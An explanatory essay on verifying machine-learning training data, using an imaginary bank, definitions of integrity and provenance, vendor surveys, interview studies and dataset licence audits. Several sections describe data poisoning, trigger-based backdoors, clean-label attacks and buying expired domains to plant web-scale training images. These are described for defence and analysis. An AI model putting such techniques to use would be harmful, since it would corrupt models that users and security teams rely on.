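# Why Cybersecurity Professionals Differ in How Far They Can Verify Training Data

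## What it means to verify training data

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns from. A spam filter learns from old emails, a malware detector from old programs, and a chatbot from a large share of the public web. Because the examples shape how the model behaves, official guidance tells security teams to verify them, which usually means confirming that the data is accurate and comes from its stated source. Cybersecurity professionals give conflicting accounts of whether they can do this, partly because their circumstances differ. A team with a few thousand records of its own is in a very different position from one that licenses a finished model. The accounts also conflict because "verify" can refer to at least four different checks.

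### How data enters a model

In supervised learning, each example has a label, the answer that the model should learn to give, such as "phishing" or "harmless" for an email. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes how a training algorithm adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. For examples x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the algorithm looks for the model f with the smallest sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all n examples, where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The formula does not include whether a label is true, so a false label affects the model in the same way as a true one.

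So nobody writes the filter's rule by hand, and an error in the examples can become an error in the rule. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, states that models "learn their decision logic from data" and that an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on different data at several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of low-quality text, mostly from the internet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of carefully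 made examples, usually good answers to typical requests. Developers then often collect a similarly scarce and carefully made set of human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train the model towards the preferred kind.

The small datasets used later in training deserve more attention than their size suggests. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that capability improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the refinement that follows pre-training. A team that inspected an entire pre-training corpus would still miss the instructions and human ratings used afterwards.

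Data also keeps arriving once a model is in use. Attackers invent new malware, companies merge, and staff change their habits, so a model trained on last year's examples slowly becomes less accurate on this year's. Practitioners call this data drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. The NSA guidance calls for fresh checks each time new data or user feedback goes into the model, because earlier checks don't cover those additions.

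### A bank with three kinds of training data

The security team of an imaginary bank uses three models. The first is a phishing filter that the team trains from scratch on 20,000 of the bank's own emails, labelled by its analysts. The second is another company's model, which the team fine-tunes on a threat-intelligence feed it buys, a stream of reports on malicious addresses, files and techniques. The third is a large language model that the team licenses and uses without changing it, and which its developer trained on about a billion documents.

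For the phishing filter, the bank is a *builder*. It trains the model itself and holds every example. For the fine-tuned model, it is an *adapter*. It holds the data it used for fine-tuning but cannot see the data used to train the original model, which is usually a far larger set. For the licensed model, it is a *buyer*. It has no training data, only the product and whatever the developer chooses to disclose. NIST observes that this division of labour is more common in generative AI than in older predictive systems, with different organisations often collecting the data, training the model and building the applications.

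Adapters can verify less than they might think. If the bank checks every entry in the purchased feed and finds no fault, it has still learned nothing about the data behind the original model, and faults in that data can still affect the adapted model. NIST cites research in which malicious behaviour planted in a pre-trained model persisted after users fine-tuned it.

An organisation's role depends on the model, and this bank has all three roles at once. Its head of security would need to know which model is meant before saying whether the team can verify the training data.

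### Four questions inside one word

One record in the phishing set, for example, is an email in which a supposed payroll supplier asks an employee to confirm account details on a linked page. The email is a phishing attempt, so its correct label is "phishing". The bank might want to know four things about this record.

*Accuracy* is whether the record and its label are true of the world. Nobody can settle this from the file alone. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that accuracy needs an external reference, and for collected data that reference is the world itself. Checking accuracy here means finding out where the link led, or asking the real supplier.

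*Integrity* means the data has not changed since a known moment. If the bank took a fingerprint of the file on Tuesday, a matching fingerprint on Friday rules out changes in between, but the file could still have been changed on Monday.

*Authenticity* means that the data comes from the party named as its source. NIST's online glossary includes this definition, that data "originated from its purported source", along with looser ones about being genuine and trustworthy.

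*Provenance* is the origin, ownership and custody of the data, including the rights attached to it. It includes *data lineage*, the record of the steps the data passed through between source and training set. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on a web crawl. The addresses the text came from are part of its lineage, while whether the developer obtained it lawfully and whether it contains copyrighted work or personal data belong to provenance in the wider sense. For the payroll email, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, offer a usable list of what to record: the source, the method and date of collection, who collected it, each cleaning step with a person and a date, and who applied the label and when.

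Each of these can hold while another fails. Suppose a hurried analyst mislabels the payroll email as "harmless", and the team then signs the finished file. The signature is valid, the file is unchanged, and the log shows who applied the label and when, but the label is wrong. Now suppose a colleague notices the mistake a month later and corrects it directly in the stored copy without telling anyone. The label is now correct, but the file fails the integrity check because it has changed since it was signed.

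Correctly labelled data can also be inauthentic. The same email might reach the bank with the right label but in a file that falsely names an industry sharing group as its sender. Or it might be in an archive folder from before a merger, with the right label and a fingerprint that matches one from 2022, but nobody remembers who labelled it or whether the bank may use it for training. Provenance can be defective even when the lineage log is perfect, for instance if the licence for the threat feed forbids using it to train models.

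Professionals do not use these words consistently, and definitions also vary in the standards they work from. The *integrity* entry in NIST's *Glossary* lists more than twenty definitions. Most amount to "not altered without authority". Several add authenticity, and one includes preserving the "original quality and accuracy" of data, which comes close to guaranteeing that the data are true. The *Glossary* warns readers not to treat its entries as official or preferred definitions. The NSA guidance uses an even broader definition from the US intelligence community, in which integrity is "the degree to which data can be trusted" given its provenance, lineage and conformance with business rules. For data in transit, the guidance keeps the narrow sense of no unexpected change.

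Specialists in attacks on machine learning use "integrity" in another sense. In the NIST taxonomy, an "integrity violation" occurs when an attacker forces a model to make the predictions the attacker wants. An attacker can do this even when the training file matches its fingerprint, by adding bad examples before anyone takes the fingerprint. Two colleagues could therefore both say they have "verified integrity" when one has compared fingerprints and the other has tested the model.

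The term "provenance" is only a little more settled. NIST's *provenance* entry describes a chronology of origin, development, ownership, location and changes, which is close to the sense given above. But NNLM's *Data Provenance*, a glossary page from the Network of the National Library of Medicine in the United States, treats "data lineage" as a synonym. A shared format for provenance records was also still being developed in May 2026, when the standards body OASIS released a first draft for public comment in its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

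Whatever format provenance takes, someone still has to judge the data from it. *PROV-XML* (Moreau, 2012), a draft from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information that people can use to assess the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of data. Similarly, according to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed notes on the origin and editing of a media file, do not alone show whether the content is "true".

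### Mistakes and attacks

If a payroll email is labeled "harmless", its record in the training data looks the same whether a tired analyst chose the label by mistake or someone chose it to help such emails get through.

*Data poisoning* is the deliberate version, in which an adversary adds or alters training data to change how the model behaves. Security tools were early targets. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam classification, a task very similar to that of the bank's phishing filter. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, sorts the attacks by aim. An untargeted attack degrades the model overall, so that the bank's filter becomes useless and staff stop heeding it. A targeted attack changes the answer only for chosen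 cases, perhaps emails from one fraudster's domain. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The filter might catch phishing as well as before but let through emails with a certain odd phrase in the footer.

Checking a random sample of training data can give a fair estimate of how many labels are wrong by accident, but it gives little assurance that an attacker hasn't planted a few bad emails. Suppose that 2 per cent of the bank's 20,000 labels are wrong by accident. A random sample of 500 emails should include about ten of the 400 bad labels, enough to estimate the error rate. If an attacker has instead planted 20 emails, the same sample will miss all of them about three times in five. Whether 20 emails would be enough to do harm depends on the attack.

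Poisoned training data can be accurately labeled. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker has no control over the labels and instead manipulates the content of the examples, each of which can carry the label a careful reviewer would give it. A team could confirm every label in the set and still train a compromised model, because checking labels for accuracy is different from checking examples for manipulation.

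Sources disagree somewhat about how easily an attack can be detected. The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that gradual changes in the performance of a model in use suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise it. Hershkovitz stresses that a well-designed attack leaves performance on clean test data intact, so the poisoned model passes routine evaluation. Ordinary data cleaning can make tampering harder to detect, because normalising and deduplicating records may remove the small irregularities that would have revealed it. The rule of thumb probably works for crude, untargeted attacks, but a backdoor may not change performance until it is triggered.

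### Ability and belief

Professionals differ both in what they can check and in what they believe anyone can check. The bank's analysts can open any of their 20,000 emails, but not the billion documents used to train the licensed model. Even two people with the same data and tools may disagree about what can be verified. One analyst sees a valid signature on the threat feed and counts the feed as verified. Her colleague replies that nobody has confirmed that the addresses in it are malicious, and that nobody will because there are so many entries. Both describe the feed correctly. Beliefs can also be mistaken, as when a team concludes from a good score on clean test data that the training set contained no poisoned examples.

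Official advice allows for either a strict or a lenient view of verification. The NSA guidance states that the security of AI systems depends on "thorough verification of training data". It also asks users to verify a dataset only "as much as possible" before taking it in, and calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". Hershkovitz sets a more modest aim for public-sector systems, which is to know where data came from, how it entered, how much confidence it deserves and what to do when that confidence fails, "not perfect trust in data". Someone who requires thorough verification must conclude that the bank cannot verify its licensed model. Someone who applies Hershkovitz's standard might conclude that the purchased feed can be verified, given a supplier's name, a delivery log, a reasoned estimate of the feed's reliability and a plan for withdrawing the model if the feed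 turns out to be bad.

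## What surveys and interviews show about the differences

Surveys of security leaders seem to contradict one another about training data. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) reports that 78 per cent of organisations cannot validate data before it enters training, and 77 per cent cannot trace where their training data came from. Yet 86 per cent of security leaders surveyed by IO, a security and compliance company, said they felt prepared for data poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. When the consultancy PwC asked executives which threats they were least ready to face, attacks on AI systems came first, as Markovic reported in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026). Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* reports a second, larger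 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Sponsor's business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks, forecast | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders | Late 2025 | Software for controlling and logging exchanges of sensitive data | 78% lack validation before training; 77% cannot trace origin |
| IO, in Infosecurity Magazine | 3,000 IT security leaders in the UK and US | 2025 | Security and compliance platform | 26% report a poisoning attack; 86% feel prepared for one |
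| Kiteworks, annual survey | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | Spring 2026 | As above | 72% cannot trace AI outputs to source data |
| PwC, in Markovic | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries | May to July 2026 | Consulting and audit | Half of security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among their five biggest gaps |

In all four surveys, people described their own organisations, and nobody inspected a dataset. The surveys also used different questions, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

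### What the 78 per cent measures

Kiteworks does not print its questionnaire, so the exact wording is unknown. The best clue is a chart of six controls for training data, which shows that 78 per cent of organisations do not have "pre-training validation" in place. Respondents probably reported whether their organisation had each control, and Kiteworks then described those without this one as organisations that "can't validate".

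Being able to check data is different from having a validation procedure. A team with 20,000 emails may be able to check them but never have set up a procedure for it. Another team could say that validation is in place because it runs an automatic format check on every incoming file, even if no one has looked at a label.

Sources have also since described the 78 per cent figure in different ways. Kiteworks writes at one point of firms training models "without validating input data integrity", and at another that the 78 per cent could not tell a regulator whether a model contains personal information. Kiteworks' later article *AI Governance Enforcement* says these firms cannot prove that their data meets "quality, legality, or consent requirements". SecurityInfoWatch's *Most Enterprises Can’t Prove Where Their Data Lives, New Research Warns* says they cannot validate the quality of the training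 data used by "external AI systems", which would be other companies' data.

For the imaginary bank, these are separate jobs. Software could search the 20,000 emails for customers' names in an afternoon. A lawyer would need to judge whether the bank may lawfully train on them, and nobody at the bank can examine the data behind the licensed model without the developer's help. The "external" reading has little support in the original report, because only the party doing the training can validate data before training.

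Kiteworks also never states how many of the 225 respondents work for organisations that train or fine-tune models. It writes as if all of them did, although 4 per cent reported no AI use at all in answer to another question. An organisation that only buys models would truthfully answer that it has no validation in place. If half of the organisations only used other companies' models, the 22 per cent with validation would all belong to the other half, and 44 per cent of the organisations that train or fine-tune models would have it, which is still a minority.

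The same gap affects one of Kiteworks' findings. Among organisations that cannot recover their training data after an incident, 10 per cent name personal information in that data as a concern, against 29 per cent of those that can. Kiteworks concludes that the first group doesn't see the problem. That may be true of some of them, but an organisation that trains no models would also have nothing to recover and little reason to worry.

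Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the survey's results because it sells a gateway that controls and logs what data AI systems reach. *AI Governance Enforcement* describes the failures the survey found and then turns to that product. The market research firm Centiment recruited the respondents, 97 per cent of whom work for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, so the survey provides almost no evidence about small firms. Even a perfectly random sample of 225 would leave a margin of error of about five percentage points either side of the 78 per cent figure. A disclaimer adds that Kiteworks used AI to analyse the data and help write the text. The figure is still reasonable evidence that most large organisations have no formal step for checking training data, but it is weak evidence that they would be unable to check it if they tried.

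### What the 2026 survey adds

The 459 respondents in Kiteworks' annual survey mostly answered questions about what data AI systems already in use can reach, who logs this, and who can stop the systems. In the figure nearest to provenance, 72 per cent cannot trace an AI system's output back to the data that produced it, which is the opposite direction from the 2025 figure. Only 64 per cent of the organisations had deployed AI, so if the 72 per cent is a share of all respondents, the survey's stated default, up to half of that group may have had no outputs to trace.

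The survey is more useful as evidence about self-reporting. A third of respondents reported that their organisation forwards logs of AI data access to a central monitoring platform, but only 29 per cent reported that it generates any such logs. Kiteworks acknowledges that these figures are inconsistent and suggests that some people answered with their organisation's policy or intention in mind. In addition, 49 per cent could not name their own log management platform without asking a colleague. Someone who doesn't know which product collects the logs may not know whether a data science team elsewhere in the company checks its labels.

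Job titles are further evidence of this, since only about three in ten respondents held one in security. Most of the others ran IT departments or were chief information or technology officers, so attributing the result to security professionals is imprecise.

Kiteworks also gives inconsistent figures for the share of organisations able to shut down a misbehaving AI agent, with 30 per cent in some places and 21 per cent in another. Small differences between this survey and the 2025 one therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

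### Feeling prepared

IO's 26 per cent and 86 per cent figures come from the same survey, so at least 12 per cent of respondents, nearly half of those attacked, reported a poisoning attack and also felt prepared for one. This is plausible, since a firm that has dealt with an attack may have learned from it.

The 86 per cent looks less informative beside the answers about other threats. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 89 per cent felt prepared for AI-generated phishing, 88 for misinformation, 87 for AI-driven malware, 86 for employees' unapproved use of AI tools and 84 for deepfake impersonation. Companies have decades of experience and well-established products for defending against phishing, but few have comparable experience with poisoned training data. One would expect the scores to differ by more than five points if people had weighed each threat separately, so they seem to reflect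 general professional confidence more than preparedness for each threat.

Sam Peters, IO's chief product officer, says the 86 per cent feel prepared to detect, defend against and recover from poisoning, but he questions this confidence, adding "Whether that's actually true or not". A vendor might want to exaggerate the number of attacks, but it gains little from customers who think they are already safe. So the respondents probably did express this confidence, whether or not it was justified.

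PwC's result conflicts with IO's less than it seems to, because PwC asked for a ranking. An executive could truthfully tell IO that she felt prepared for poisoning and tell PwC that attacks on AI systems were among her five weakest areas, since even a well-defended company has five weakest areas. PwC's category of attacks on AI systems also covered both subtle changes to a finished model's inputs and changes to its training data. Poisoning appeared in a separate question about AI-enabled attacks, where more than half of the leaders asked put it in their top five.

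PwC's count of the measures companies have taken is more telling than either opinion. According to Markovic, the average company had three of seven data risk measures in place across the whole organisation, and only about half had implemented data classification, the basic step of identifying sensitive data. These answers are also self-reported, but companies are less likely to be wrong about whether they have a particular measure in place than about how ready they are.

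The Kiteworks and IO figures can also both be true. If the same organisations had answered both surveys, at least 64 per cent of them would have felt prepared for poisoning without validating data before training (86 minus the 22 that validate). These organisations might rely on restricted access to their data, backups for retraining, or monitoring the finished model for odd behaviour. Each of these helps against some attacks, but none would reveal that a purchased dataset had arrived already bad.

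### How a firm would know that it had been poisoned

A quarter of firms report an attack on their training data, which is odd if most don't check it. A firm can learn of an attack without checking if storage logs show an intruder's login, a supplier sends a warning, or the model starts failing so badly that somebody investigates. But many attacks would go unnoticed this way. Peters notes that malicious insiders are notoriously difficult to detect because they have legitimate access. A well-made backdoor would also give nobody a reason to investigate.

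Firms can also report attacks that never happened. If the bank's phishing filter gets worse after retraining, the team might suspect poisoning when the cause was an analyst mislabelling a batch. The definition of an attack may also be broad. Infosecurity Magazine says poisoning occurs when threat actors "seek to interfere" with training data, which would include failed attempts.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of firms that attackers have really poisoned, d the share of those that notice, and f the share of unpoisoned firms that wrongly believe they were attacked. The share of firms reporting an attack is then

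r = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that attackers have poisoned half of all firms, that half of the victims notice, and that 2 per cent of the other firms raise a false alarm. The survey result would be 26 per cent. If attackers had poisoned only a tenth of firms, half of the victims noticed, and 23 per cent of the other firms raised a false alarm, the result would also be about 26 per cent. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases because it measures only the share of firms that report poisoning. Peters suspects that the true share of poisoned firms is higher than 26 per cent. It might be, but it could also be lower if false alarms have inflated the survey result.

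Kiteworks makes a related point about employees' use of unapproved AI tools, writing that detection gaps "look identical to clean environments from the outside". The logic is sound and applies equally to poisoning, but Kiteworks' own data don't illustrate it well. Organisations in the Middle East, which have the weakest detection, report the fewest discoveries of unapproved tools in one chapter and the most, at 76 per cent, in another. Organisations with the fewest security controls also report AI incidents far more often than those with the most (91 against 34 per cent), although they should be worse at noticing them. Perhaps their incidents are so frequent or so obvious that even poor detection finds them.

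So a security manager who reports no poisoning could work at a firm with clean data or at one that never checked.

### What people who build models do with their data

Interviews give a better idea of what happens inside a company. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked 21 data scientists and engineers why industry so rarely defends machine learning against attack. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security, so that the study would not attract only people who already cared about it. The interviews averaged 80 minutes and began with participants' ordinary work, to see whether anyone would raise security unprompted. The researchers defined attacks on machine learning only towards the end.

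Nearly half of the participants had never heard of such attacks, and only one had ever implemented a defence. The researchers grouped the reasons under three headings: knowing about the threat, judging one's own risk, and doing something about it. A team would have to address them in roughly that order.

Many participants had never had a reason to learn about attacks on models, because their projects, degrees and compulsory training almost never required it. Corporate security courses covered passwords and phishing. Research papers covered the subject, but participants found them hard to read and harder to apply. One participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

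The exception was a participant who worked on defence intelligence and saw hostile manipulation "all the time". Even this participant's clients did not ask for protection, and the team had to persuade its own data suppliers that the problem was real.

Participants who knew about attacks often misjudged their exposure. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to attacks, and none monitored models for them. They measured accuracy, tried unusual inputs, or waited for clients to complain. One compared current data statistically with the previous month's, which might reveal drift or a crude attack but probably not a few carefully made examples. Another, who worked with sensitive financial data, assumed that the company's security team would stop any attack before it reached the models. But an ordinary security team guards networks and accounts, and a harmful example can arrive in a legitimate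 delivery of data.

The findings about daily work are the most relevant to verification. Data scientists often did not know how their data had been gathered or cleaned, and engineers who prepared data did not know what models it would feed. Several participants considered their data internal and therefore safe, though they did not know how others had protected it. "We just get it from [the client] and then we train," one explained. If asked whether they could verify their training data, these people might have said yes because it came from a known client. By the definitions used here, they believed the data was authentic but had not checked its accuracy or integrity.

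This division of labour helps attackers because they can add a backdoor during data collection and its effects appear only once the model is in use, perhaps several months and two handovers later. Mink and colleagues found that machine-learning teams rarely talked to security teams, and that nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models. Some participants felt a personal duty to protect them, while others assigned the job to the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company.

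Those who wanted to act faced practical obstacles. Projects were short, and none of the participants knew of a ready-made defence. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant thought customers would accept that if an attack could ruin the project. Another, whose models served a bank, thought any loss of accuracy would be unacceptable because it would cost money.

Two earlier studies found much the same. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, including the leaders of security and machine-learning teams, and found that most organisations lacked tools to protect their models and wanted guidance. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners mixed up ordinary computer security with attacks on machine learning, and that some considered those attacks someone else's responsibility.

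Mink and colleagues avoid generalising from their 21 freelancers, most of them young men. They asked about defence against attackers, not about accidental errors or records of origin. The interviews are also at least three years old. Awareness has probably grown since then, given how many leaders in PwC's 2026 survey ranked poisoning among their top concerns, but this doesn't show that the people handling the data have started checking it.

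### Whether a security background makes people more concerned

Many of Mink's participants lacked security training, and people who have it might see the problem differently. To test this, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. They report an "expertise effect", in which concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with work experience or education in security, but not with either in machine learning. Concern about privacy was associated with education but not with work experience.

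The study doesn't establish that this is why colleagues disagree. One problem is that the item used to measure concern, as printed in the appendix, is about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". The answers in the appendix's tables range from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", which fits a different item, about how relevant security is to machine learning. Neither item measures how worried a person is.

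The other problem is that Kakkad and colleagues miscalculated Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that background and answers are unrelated, then adds up the probabilities of every possible table of results that is no more likely than the observed one. A small total suggests a link. Kakkad and colleagues instead calculated the probability of the observed table alone, and reported 0.017 for security experience. With 12 people spread over five levels of experience, any single table is improbable. The full total for that table is 0.80, which is no evidence of a link. One of the three people without security experience called security extremely relevant to machine learning, and so did one of the two with more than ten years of it.

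Eight respondents answered a question about how an attacker might harm a neural network, and five chose poisoning the training data. Two respondents recommended filtering data before training. So at least some professionals see training data as the obvious point of attack, whereas most of Mink's participants did not.

### Seven possible explanations

Kiteworks' questions on validation and tracing come closest to measuring directly whether security staff can verify training data. A better survey would include questions about one named model, one named check, and the evidence the respondent had seen. Without such a survey, seven reasons why professionals differ remain plausible: what they mean by "verify", their role, the source of their data, how much data they have, the threat they have in mind, their expertise, and their budget. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for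 others.

The best-supported explanation for the differences is that people mean different things by the same words. Kiteworks and one trade publication explained a single percentage in at least four ways, and respondents who saw only a short phrase in a questionnaire could interpret it just as freely.

Role almost certainly matters too, though none of these surveys separates builders, adapters and buyers. Even a government can be in the buyer's position. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reports this view from a survey of 111 national security practitioners, which the Institute for Security and Technology conducted between April and July 2026. The respondents also worried that the US government depends so heavily on the industry's expertise that the industry could capture its own regulators. They were concerned about AI companies' claims in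 general, but claims about training data are especially hard for outsiders to check.

The source of the data affects how much people think they need to check, as the participants who trusted client data show. The source also limits what they can check. In Kiteworks' 2025 survey, only 36 per cent of organisations had any visibility into how their partners handle data in AI systems.

The surveys contain almost nothing about how much data an organisation trains on, whether 20,000 examples or a billion. They do record how many people it employs, but that is a poor substitute. Kiteworks scored organisations from 0 to 100 on 11 security controls, none of which was a check on training data, and the averages barely varied with size. They were 38.9 for organisations with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, 41.1 for those with 10,000 to 25,000, and 37.1 for the largest.

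The clearest case of threat making a difference is the defence participant in Mink's study, who regularly saw deliberate manipulation and worked with specialists in it, while others worried mainly about leaks or model mistakes. A team can reasonably be satisfied with a random sample of labels only if it is thinking of accidents and not an adversary. Kakkad's 12 answers add little about expertise, but Mink and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, which found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced people's concern about attacks.

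The evidence on money conflicts. Mink's participants blamed tight budgets and deadlines, but Kiteworks found that organisations spending at least a quarter of their IT budget on cybersecurity scored only 39.7 on its 11 controls, against 39.2 for the whole sample. The high spenders make up more than half of that sample, so the rest must have averaged about 38.6, which makes the gap slightly larger. The share of a budget also doesn't show how much money was spent. The defence participant estimated that a proper defence would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year, which a small company couldn't afford even if it spent its whole IT budget on security.

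## Where training data comes from and how much of it a team can see

How much a team can check depends largely on where its training data came from. The imaginary bank can open every email in its phishing set and talk to the analyst who labelled it, but it can read only what the developer chose to publish about the training data for its licensed language model. Most training data falls between these two cases, and one model often draws on several sources.

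| Source | What the team can inspect | Who controls the content | Common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own records | Every record, and often the person who made it | The firm, though outsiders write some of it | Stale or conflicting records |
| Purchased or partner data | Every record delivered, but not how the supplier made it | The supplier | Errors from before delivery |
| Crowd-labelled data | Examples and labels, but rarely the labellers | The labellers and whoever instructs them | Careless or uninformed labels |
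| Public datasets | Every record and the documentation | The creators and anyone who repackaged the data | Missing or wrong licences, lost sources |
| Web crawls | In practice, a sample | Website owners and anyone who can post on their sites | Changed, vanished or planted content |
| Machine-generated data | Every output, but not the data behind the generating model | The model's developer and whoever wrote the prompts | Inherited errors, restrictive terms |
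| Data inside a bought model | Only what the developer discloses | The developer | Vague or missing descriptions |

### What practitioners report using

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who work directly with AI models or their data. Only about one in seven worked for a cybersecurity company, so the survey is better evidence of the data that practitioners have than of what security staff think about it. Nearly half fine-tuned models from third parties, while about a quarter used no third-party models at all. The survey excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about buyers. Training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples were common, a range that includes the bank's 20,000 emails.

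About 72 per cent of participants reported that outsiders could not access their training data, and about 7 per cent that it was public. Among those with closed data, 47 per cent used nothing from public sources, but at least 42 per cent used some, and about one in six got more than half of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues point out that someone could tamper with public data at its source, before a firm collects it.

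Participants who knew more about AI, and those at companies with more AI experience, tended to use less public data, though both correlations were weak (about −0.23 and −0.24). Neither security knowledge nor company size was significantly linked to where the data came from or who could access it. Grosse's earlier survey found that knowledge of machine-learning security influenced people's concern about attacks, so such knowledge may affect what people worry about more than what data they use.

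The questionnaire also asked how easy it was to assess the quality of the training data, which is very close to asking whether people can verify it. Answers on a scale from 1 to 100 averaged about 50, and half fell between roughly 25 and 75, as they would if people had picked numbers at random. The researchers left the question out of their analysis because they thought the answers contained too little information. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between teams, but the survey could not separate those from guesswork.

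### Data from inside the firm, from suppliers and from labellers

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, write in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that a developer who collects data from scratch has more control over it, which can make attacks much harder. They add that a lot depends on whether the developer also controls the environment the data comes from. The bank controls its email archive, but strangers write many of the emails in it. A fraudster can't open the archive or choose a label, but can add an example by sending the bank an email. Attackers can add to other security data in the same way, since they write the malware and make the login attempts that detection systems learn from.

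Records that a team can open may still be outdated or contradictory. In CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes companies that feed language models from personnel systems, old shared folders, stale email archives and databases that contradict each other. He says they have no "clean reference point". If the bank's personnel system names one payroll supplier and its accounts department names another, an analyst labelling the payroll email can see both records and still not know which is right. Models probably use much of the material Lee describes only to look up answers, not for training. But a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents would take them from the same sources.

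Some firms may not know which records they hold. Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data, according to a survey by the security vendor Thales (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data*). Thales sells data protection, so it benefits from a high figure.

The bank can open every entry in the threat feed it buys, but it cannot see how the supplier decided an address was malicious unless the contract gives it a right to ask. Berghoff and colleagues recommend cryptographic protection against tampering during delivery. They also warn that even with a trusted source, nobody can be sure the data was correct before it was sent. Attackers may have corrupted it, or it may contain ordinary mistakes, as mislabelled entries can make up as much as 30 per cent of a dataset.

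Crowd-labelled data comes from many workers, most of whom the firm will never meet. The team can read each example and its label, but usually not the reasoning behind the label. This matters for security data because even a careful outside worker who doesn't know which company runs the bank's payroll has little chance of telling a real payroll email from a good imitation. Berghoff and colleagues advise developers to examine any automated labelling routines, consider how reliable the human labellers are, and check random samples of labels from machines or outside workers.

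### Public datasets

Anyone can download and read a public dataset, but it is often much harder to find out where the text came from and what a user may do with it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers commonly use for fine-tuning. Annotators gathered licence information from hosting sites and papers, then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the datasets by whether the licence allowed commercial use, allowed only non-commercial or academic use, or could not be found.

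They then compared their results with the licences shown on three popular sites.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence shown | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category as the audit | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Too permissive, as the audit counts it | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Restricted datasets shown as open to commercial use | 58 of 432 | 122 of 432 | 7 of 432 |

The annotators found a licence for all but 31 per cent of the datasets, so in most cases where a site showed none, the information existed elsewhere and a team with enough time could have found it.

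The "too permissive" rates overstate the problem because they include cases where the audit found a restriction and the site showed no licence, which a careful user would treat as a reason to look further. It is more dangerous when a site states that commercial use is allowed but the real licence forbids it. This happened to more than a quarter of the restricted datasets on Hugging Face but almost none on Papers with Code (last row of the table, calculated from the audit's published counts). Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistake the licence for a repository's code for the licence for its data.

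The original sources were also hard to trace. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find out where the text in these datasets had come from. For 7 per cent of the datasets, the sources included web pages that the creators had not identified. People often combine datasets into collections and then combine the collections, citing only the most recent version, which hides the earlier sources.

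Restrictions are also becoming more common. Of the datasets released in 2023, 61 per cent allowed only non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20 per cent in earlier years. The Initiative later studied the websites behind the datasets as well, and *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites its finding that up to 45 per cent of the content was restricted. A team therefore needs to know when someone last checked the rights, as well as what the check found.

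The audit concerned documentation, and the licences in it were the creators' own statements. It did not test whether the examples were true.

### Lists of web addresses

Many public image datasets contain the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, has 5.86 billion entries, each with an image's address and a caption. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how its makers extracted these entries from the archive of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has collected public web pages since 2008. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies could infringe copyright or expose personal data. So each user downloads the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the makers collected those addresses.

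The list of addresses stays the same, but the owner of each address can change what is there. Domain names are also rented, so when the holder stops paying, somebody else can take over the name and every address under it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of images on expired domains in ten popular image datasets, and in three more that appeared after the paper first circulated. The share ranged from 0.09 per cent in one of the newest datasets to 6.48 per cent in the oldest, from 2010.

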